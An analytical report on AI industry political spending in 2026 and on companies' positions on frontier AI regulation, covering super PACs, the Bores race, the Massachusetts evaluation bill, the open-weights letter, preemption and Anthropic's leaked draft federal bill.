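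Some in the industry blame Anthropic for the whole contest. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, calling Leading the Future a direct response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation. Without that role, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." His association opposed both California bills, so he has some reason to blame their best-known corporate supporter. The timing only partly supports him. Anthropic had written favourably about SB 1047 a year before Leading the Future launched, but it endorsed SB 53 two weeks after the launch. The Senate had voted down the moratorium on state AI laws the month before the launch, and Fairshake had just shown that this kind of spending could win elections. Either would have been reason enough to start a super PAC.

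### Meta's committees

Meta set up its own committees to influence state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $45 million in American Tech Excellence and $20 million in a committee for California. On 22 June 2026 the tracker listed both as dormant. Two smaller Meta committees had spent $1.9 million on state races in Texas and Illinois. Trackers that rely on federal filings miss most of this money, because committees for state races report to state agencies.

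Meta's choice to enter state politics makes sense for a company that objects to rules on AI models, since states have passed all such rules in the US. Leading the Future has entered state politics too. In May it endorsed 16 Republican legislators in eight states and promoted them through Build American AI, which did not have to disclose what it spent.

### Public First Action

Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. The third, Public First, mostly passes money to the other two. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, lead the two partisan super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

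In February, Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action and listed the nonprofit's goals. The group wants politicians to require developers to be open about how they manage risks, and to oppose preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards than the states have. It also wants export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Critics suspect that such rules would also suit Anthropic's business.

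Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million on 21 July and said that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The company's money therefore pays for public education and policy work. But a donor who would otherwise have paid for that work can now give to the super PACs instead, so the restriction limits the network's campaigning less than it appears to. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so most of its money came from other donors.

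Nobody outside the group knows who most of those other donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this in April, when the super PACs held at least $5.5 million in hidden money. By 30 September, the nonprofit had given the three super PACs about $24 million, roughly four-fifths of all they had raised, according to FEC filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Anthropic's gifts could not be used for this, so the money must have come from other donors. The secrecy is legal, but it looks bad in a group that demands openness from AI developers. Leading the Future's super PACs took nearly all their money from donors they named, although its own nonprofit is just as secretive.

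### Company money and personal gifts

Press accounts often describe the two networks as OpenAI against Anthropic. OpenAI rejected that description in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it has given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that the Brockmans acted on their own behalf.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz** | $50 million | Leading the Future | Filings name the two men, though some reports credit their firm |
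| **Greg and Anna Brockman** | $25 million | Leading the Future | Their own |
| **Meta** | At least $65 million | Its own committees | The company's |
| **Anthropic** | $40 million | Public First Action | The company's, barred from use in elections |
| **Dario Amodei** | $1 million | Public First's super PAC | His own |

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, "was consulted" when the founders were setting up the super PAC. She said he had no current involvement, and Lehane has since said that he dislikes some of the network's tactics. His early advice means that OpenAI and the super PAC are less separate than OpenAI's statement suggests, but it falls far short of funding or control.

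Anthropic also has a conventional corporate PAC, called AnthroPAC. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). AnthroPAC can give money directly to candidates and planned to support both parties.

### Which side spent more

The answer changed during the year and depends on which committees one counts. The figures below are independent expenditures, money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

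| Date in 2026 | Opponents of stricter rules | Supporters of stricter rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late June, all AI super PACs** | $22 million | Nearly $28 million | 1 to 1.3 |
| **July, the two networks only** | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | 1.2 to 1 |
| **Early December, the two networks only** | $37.6 million | $26.4 million | 1.4 to 1 |

The June figures, which Rogelberg took from Transformer, include safety groups outside the Public First network. Those groups spent heavily in Manhattan, which put supporters of regulation ahead. The December figure for Public First combines $18.5 million from its Democratic arm, as counted by Transformer, with $7.9 million from its Republican arm, as reported in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Leading the Future finished ahead, but by much less than its early funds suggested.

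### The campaign over Alex Bores

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that he would be its first target. He was far from leading a crowded field at the time, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attention helped him.

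The network's first advertisement attacked Bores's support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS. By January, Think Big was instead attacking his former job as an engineer at Palantir, a company many Democrats dislike. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the new advertisement contained false statements, but City & State (2026) reported that the super PAC would not withdraw it. The attack was odd for this group because one of Leading the Future's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, as The Texas Tribune (2026) notes. Its strategists presumably thought that Manhattan Democrats would hold his work at Palantir against Bores more readily than his support for a law regulating AI companies.

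Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Jobs and Democracy put in its first $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March both networks shared polls that supposedly showed their advertisements working, but Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found that the results contradicted each other. Jobs and Democracy had reported spending about $3.5 million in support of Bores by 5 June and $10.8 million by 22 June, the day before the primary. The money paid for television and online advertisements and a lot of mail.

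Leading the Future spent a total of about $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of the other side's spending vary more. Jobs and Democracy spent $13 million or a little more, and Rogelberg's total of $19 million includes spending by groups outside the Public First network, such as Dream NYC and You Can Push Back.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He promised to pursue the same AI regulation that Bores had wanted.

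AI money alone does not explain the result, since the side that spent more than twice as much lost. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Including Bloomberg's gift and Leading the Future's spending, about $18 million went to opposing Bores or supporting Lasher, and $19 million went to supporting Bores. These figures exclude what the candidates raised themselves. The two campaigns may largely have cancelled each other out. The attacks may still have cost Bores votes, or the publicity may have won him some. Without reliable polls from before and after the advertising, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

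Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with much the same policy. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill could find the campaign either discouraging or encouraging, since Bores lost after an $8 million attack but also attracted $19 million from people who wanted to reward him for his bill. Kovacevich, who sees both networks as sending signals to politicians, thought neither had got what it wanted and did not expect another contest like it.

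### The November results

Both networks did well in most of the spring primaries. On 19 May, all five candidates backed by either network won, as did all four in the Texas runoffs a week later. But a super PAC can improve its win rate by supporting favourites, so such records are less impressive than they look. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in 92% of its races, though its candidates won 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

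The AI networks sometimes backed the same favourite. By June, American Mission had spent $221,000 supporting Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, and Defending Our Values had spent $808,000. If elected, Hern may feel little obligation to either network because both helped him.

Both networks became cautious before the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Campaign finance observers told him that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become, mostly because of data centres and fears about jobs.

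Leading the Future made one large bet in a competitive November race, spending about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network spent about $10 million on the general election in total, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards.

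Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own record in close races was little better. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First's winning Republicans included Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, on whom it had spent $251,000 before his primary.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But most of the money in those races came from crypto, so the count is weak evidence of how AI donors fared. The crypto industry spent $64 million on the Ohio race alone, which returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate.

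The results are also poor evidence of how voters view frontier AI rules. Democrats did well across the country, and nearly two-thirds of the money Leading the Future spent in support of candidates went to Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories to anger about data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. But a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about safety plans. In a survey of more than 6,000 people earlier in the year, cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although no issue had risen faster.

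OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors.

### OpenAI's employees against its president

Many of the OpenAI employees who made political donations gave to Brockman's opponents. Pho and Waldron (2026) searched federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for donors who worked at frontier developers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local published their analysis in August as *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*.

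They found that 16 OpenAI employees had given Bores $86,000 and that 17 had given $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills, who was running for Congress in San Francisco. One employee gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Bores. Two employees, possibly including the same donor, gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for Guardrails Alliance, more than $215,000 from seven employees.

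Anthropic's staff and management supported the same side. Five employees gave Public First's super PAC a combined $2.2 million, more than twice what Amodei gave, and 45 employees gave directly to Bores. One Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 in donations that Mission Local found from that company's employees.

The OpenAI gifts total nearly $600,000, and at most three people gave more than two-thirds of it. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future over 40 times as much. A few dozen donors cannot represent a company with thousands of employees, and employees who agree with Brockman have less reason to give than those who disagree, because he has already funded their side. Some of the gifts may also have had little to do with AI, because Wiener was a local candidate with a long record on other issues and San Francisco has many Democratic donors. The gifts to Guardrails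 Alliance are better evidence, because opposing Leading the Future was part of its purpose.

Still, the filings show no comparable group on the other side. Transformer's *OpenAI*, an earlier count of donations by the company's staff, lists only one gift to Leading the Future, from Brockman. Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who this year introduced a bill to regulate AI development. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that researchers like these are hard to replace, so they can risk opposing their employer's leaders in public. Employees in most industries would be taking a bigger risk, so a lack of such donations elsewhere would not show that staff agree with management.

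## Where companies divide on audits, open models and federal law

The two election networks offered politicians a choice between more AI regulation and less, but companies' positions on particular proposals are harder to sort. In the summer of 2026, Google opposed a Massachusetts bill on outside evaluations that Anthropic supported, although the head of Google DeepMind wanted a national body to audit frontier models. OpenAI also opposed the bill and recommended Illinois's audit law instead. In October, safety groups that had usually sided with Anthropic attacked a federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress.

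### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

In July 2026, Massachusetts state senators added rules for frontier developers to an economic development bill. The disputed requirement, from the Massachusetts Senate's amendment *Senate No. 3224* (2026), is that each large frontier developer hire an outside evaluator at least once every 120 days to judge the catastrophic risks its models pose. No state requires this yet. The rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026).

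The amendment also requires a yearly audit, as Illinois's law does, to check whether the developer has followed its own safety plan and published what the law requires. An evaluator, by contrast, would assess the danger independently. It would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would have to state whether it disagreed with the developer's own risk report. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that would make the risks greater or harder to monitor. It would have to publish its findings, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering them.

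Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A bad report would hurt a developer mainly through publicity and the reactions of its customers and insurers.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and argues that the industry should not assess its own safety. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups behind SB 53, also support the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. As with SB 53, the requirement would probably change less for Anthropic than for a rival, because Anthropic seems willing to accept outside evaluators without a law.

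OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August and asked them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that Illinois's audit resembles a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear.

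The amendment does not require a release to wait for an evaluation, so any delay would be indirect. Evaluators would take up the time of engineers who also prepare releases, and a developer might hold a model back to avoid launching it just before a critical report. Fowler's comparison with car inspections also helps OpenAI less than he intended. A brief yearly inspection is enough for a car because its manufacturer already had to meet detailed federal design standards, and frontier models have no such standards.

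That gap is Google's main objection. Without agreed testing standards, it says, developers could not be sure what a result meant or whether they had complied. The amendment's dates support this objection. Evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators. Those standards would cover who may evaluate a model but not how to test it. Supporters can reply that somebody has to start testing before anyone can standardise it, and that each evaluator would have to publish its methods. California has begun with the auditors. In September Governor Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI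 auditors* (2026).

OpenAI made its case at an awkward moment, shortly after its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its preference for Illinois's law is still a notable change in the debate over audits. In 2025, California's legislators removed yearly audits from SB 53 after a trade association called them unworkable. A year later, OpenAI was recommending a yearly audit to other states. Illinois had already adopted one, so OpenAI may have been accepting a rule it could no longer prevent.

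The Massachusetts proposal may fail for reasons unrelated to these arguments. The state's House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the economic bill that has no AI rules, and six negotiators from the two chambers have had both versions since 30 July. They were still negotiating in early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, is one of the six. But one of the House's negotiators has warned that legislators might not finish all twelve of the bills then under negotiation, and this one will fail if the chambers cannot agree by 5 January. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them.

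### The July letter on open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, the day the Massachusetts Senate passed its bill, a group of technology companies and organisations published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". 高 credits Brad Smith of Microsoft with publishing it, while Constantin writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Both may be right, since Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, but neither writer establishes who drafted it.

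The number of signatories to the open letter supporting open AI models doubled in two days. The first 25 included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on 25 July, lists OpenAI among the 32 signatories. By the next day Google had joined and the total had reached 50, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Anthropic had not signed, and neither had Amazon, one of its largest investors.

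The signatories argued that open models make advanced AI cheaper and free customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot recall a published model and can hardly trace modified copies. But they said that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They wanted legislators to act against unlawful copying without restricting the technique.

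Events in Washington and China explain the timing. Earlier that month, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched leading closed American models on several benchmarks and cost far less to run. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that the White House science office and the Treasury responded by trying to restrict open releases on national security grounds.

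Many of the first signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more developers run their own models, and it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, 吕 notes. Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents computing power to people who run open models, so it can profit from both closed and open models.

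吕 attributed both OpenAI's and Anthropic's absence to their plans to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on charging high prices for closed models. But OpenAI signed at about the time the article appeared, so the planned share sale can't fully explain Anthropic's refusal. One relevant difference is that OpenAI, like Google, has released some open-weight models, while Anthropic has released none.

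The letter's signatories claimed that open models would keep a few companies from controlling AI. According to 高, Amodei replied that open weights are far from sufficient to do this, because control would pass to whoever had the most chips and computing power. His reply is a reason to doubt one benefit of open models, not to restrict them. Anthropic's case for restrictions depends on safety. Anthropic would have found it hard to sign the letter's passage on distillation in any case, since it has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using distillation to extract Claude's abilities.

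Congress has passed no law on open-weight models, and the letter has no legal force and committed its signatories to very little. A company can oppose "premature restrictions" on open models and still want outside audits of its own closed ones, so signing the letter did not mean that OpenAI and Google had adopted Meta's view of regulation.

### State laws or a national one

Anthropic publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws early on. In a guest essay in the New York Times on 5 June 2025, Amodei asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Most large technology and chip companies have lobbied for a single, loose federal framework because they do not want to follow many different state laws, 高 reports. The moratorium offered no framework, so this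 preference does not show what each company thought of it.

The moratorium was less unpopular than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against it suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Anthropic can take little credit for the result, because governors, state attorneys general and state legislators had all objected.

They objected again when supporters of preemption turned to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders in November that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that every state could add stricter rules. Anthropic has never gone that far. On 10 June 2026, after Trump urged Congress to override state AI rules, the company asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's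 *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). If Congress did pass one, Amodei wrote, preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate child safety and everything else outside the federal law's safety functions. Anthropic would therefore let Congress replace SB 53, the law it had endorsed nine months earlier, if the replacement was at least as strong.

OpenAI also wants a national law, which under Chris Lehane's "reverse federalism" plan would be modeled on the laws of a few large states. Those state laws are largely in place, because California, New York and Illinois now have similar ones, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the conservative think tank AEI. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had accused safety groups of using California to make law for everyone else, and Lehane's plan openly uses three states to do the same.

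Reverse federalism helps explain why OpenAI fought the Massachusetts bill. A much stricter law in another state would undermine the common standard and might give Congress a tougher model to copy. OpenAI warned of "fragmented oversight" in its August letters, and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally.

高 reports that Anthropic prefers states to raise the standard step by step. Both companies would thus use state laws to bring about a federal one, then let the federal law take over, but they disagree about how strict the state laws should become first. If Congress acts soon, it will have mostly mild laws to copy, while a longer deadlock will give more states time to pass something like the Massachusetts bill.

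### Why some opponents of regulation wanted settled rules

By June 2026, some executives who had welcomed Trump's promise to leave AI alone were asking for a formal system of regulation. The government had just imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier developers told Politico this improvised oversight did more harm than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

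Their complaint makes commercial sense. If a developer knows that a test takes six weeks, it can start six weeks before a launch, tell its customers when to expect the model and appeal a result that seems wrong. It cannot plan for an order that officials can impose without warning and keep in place for as long as they choose. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, described the order against Anthropic as the abrupt start of a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it made federal legislation urgent.

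An executive could want settled rules without wanting strict ones, and could ask for a formal framework mainly to limit what the government may do to developers. Many of the disputed clauses in the federal bills that followed concern those limits.

### Who could stop a release

Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or withdraw a model that failed compulsory tests. A month later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded audit body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. It is less clear whether that body could stop a release.

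Amodei and Hassabis disagree less than these descriptions suggest, because Amodei said in August that he accepted the idea of a self-regulatory body like FINRA. Hassabis's plan also fits Google's position in Massachusetts better than it first appears to, because a national audit body would have to set the testing standards that Google complained were missing. Meta and Nvidia, which oppose rules on the underlying models, reject both plans.

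Anthropic soon turned out to want tighter limits on the government than Amodei's comparison with aircraft had implied. In July the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to introducing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic held it up. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, sources told Punchbowl that Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly. They also said it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions, which are orders to stop doing something. Dropping that power would have weakened the bill, although the disclosure rule would have made it stricter. Anthropic may have objected only to the form of the power, but Amodei had publicly asked for a way to stop dangerous models a month earlier.

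By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have created a power to block unsafe models and overridden state laws, Stan reported. Others in Congress wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna called for certifying new models and imposing criminal penalties on companies, according to Semafor.

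### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine, and a spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

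Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Trahan's office that collects praise for the bill. Several of the supporters quoted there also asked for changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

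The most disputed part of Anthropic's draft is the government's power to block a model. The government could use this power only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

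Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If they consider the risk imminent, they must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department's lawyers must then convince a judge that the risk is imminent, although nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. The developer can argue that its safeguards would stop a novice, and the judge has to assess the technical evidence from scratch. Unless the court grants a temporary order, the developer may be free to release the model while the case continues.

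The court would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the bill made him "viscerally angry", and he objects that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This omission matters less than it seems because Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic risk before the court could block anything. But the one-sided requirement would give a judge who accepted that proof another reason to refuse the order.

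There is a good argument for involving a court. Within four months in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department forced its best models offline. A judge who doesn't have to defer to officials can stop them from using safety as a pretext. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, which would apparently rule out another order like the one in June. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. That reading fits the text better than David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because an agency this weak could do little to keep Anthropic's rivals out of the market. But the draft would also give even the most careless developer the same protection.

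The rules for evaluators are harder to defend. Evaluators would register with Commerce and certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The payment rule would not prevent this, because a developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and every evaluator would know that.

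The FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts text both set requirements for evaluators. The Massachusetts text would also let developers pay their evaluators, but the state's attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and could rate evaluators on the rigour of their work. Anthropic supported that text in the summer, and its own framework had suggested exploring a licensing system. In October, Anthropic circulated a bill that included neither standards for evaluators nor a licensing system.

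Both federal bills would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and leave child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. The draft would also override state laws on outside evaluation, so it would apparently have cancelled the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic was supporting at the time. The draft fell short of Anthropic's own condition that a federal law should be at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

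Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim calls this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as 2027. But he says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

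Anthropic conceded part of the criticism within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections. New wording could restore the powers of state courts, but Congress might pass a weak law on evaluators and never return to the subject. One of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is a Republican, which would make it difficult for Anthropic to argue that a Republican Congress would accept nothing stronger.

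Neither bill has passed. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers.

### Positions in December 2026

In the table, "unknown" means that a company has no known public position, which is different from being neutral. "Probably" marks an inference from 高's account of what most large technology and chip companies want.

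| | Massachusetts evaluations | Open-weights letter | State laws and preemption | Federal power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Supports | Did not sign | Would accept preemption by a federal law at least as strong | Supports, but its draft requires a court order and an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **OpenAI** | Opposes, prefers Illinois's yearly audit | Signed by 25 July | Wants similar state laws, then one national standard | Unknown |
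| **Google** | Opposes until testing standards exist | Signed by 26 July | Probably wants one federal framework | Unknown, though Hassabis proposed an industry-funded audit body |
| **Meta** | Unknown | Among the first 25 | Probably wants one federal framework | Opposes rules on the models themselves |
| **Nvidia** | Unknown | Among the first 25 | Probably wants one federal framework | Opposes rules on the models themselves |
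| **Microsoft** | Unknown | Among the first 25 | Probably wants one federal framework | Unknown |
| **xAI** | Unknown | Unknown, though Elon Musk shared the letter | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Unknown | Among the first 25 | Opposes state regulation of AI models | Unknown |
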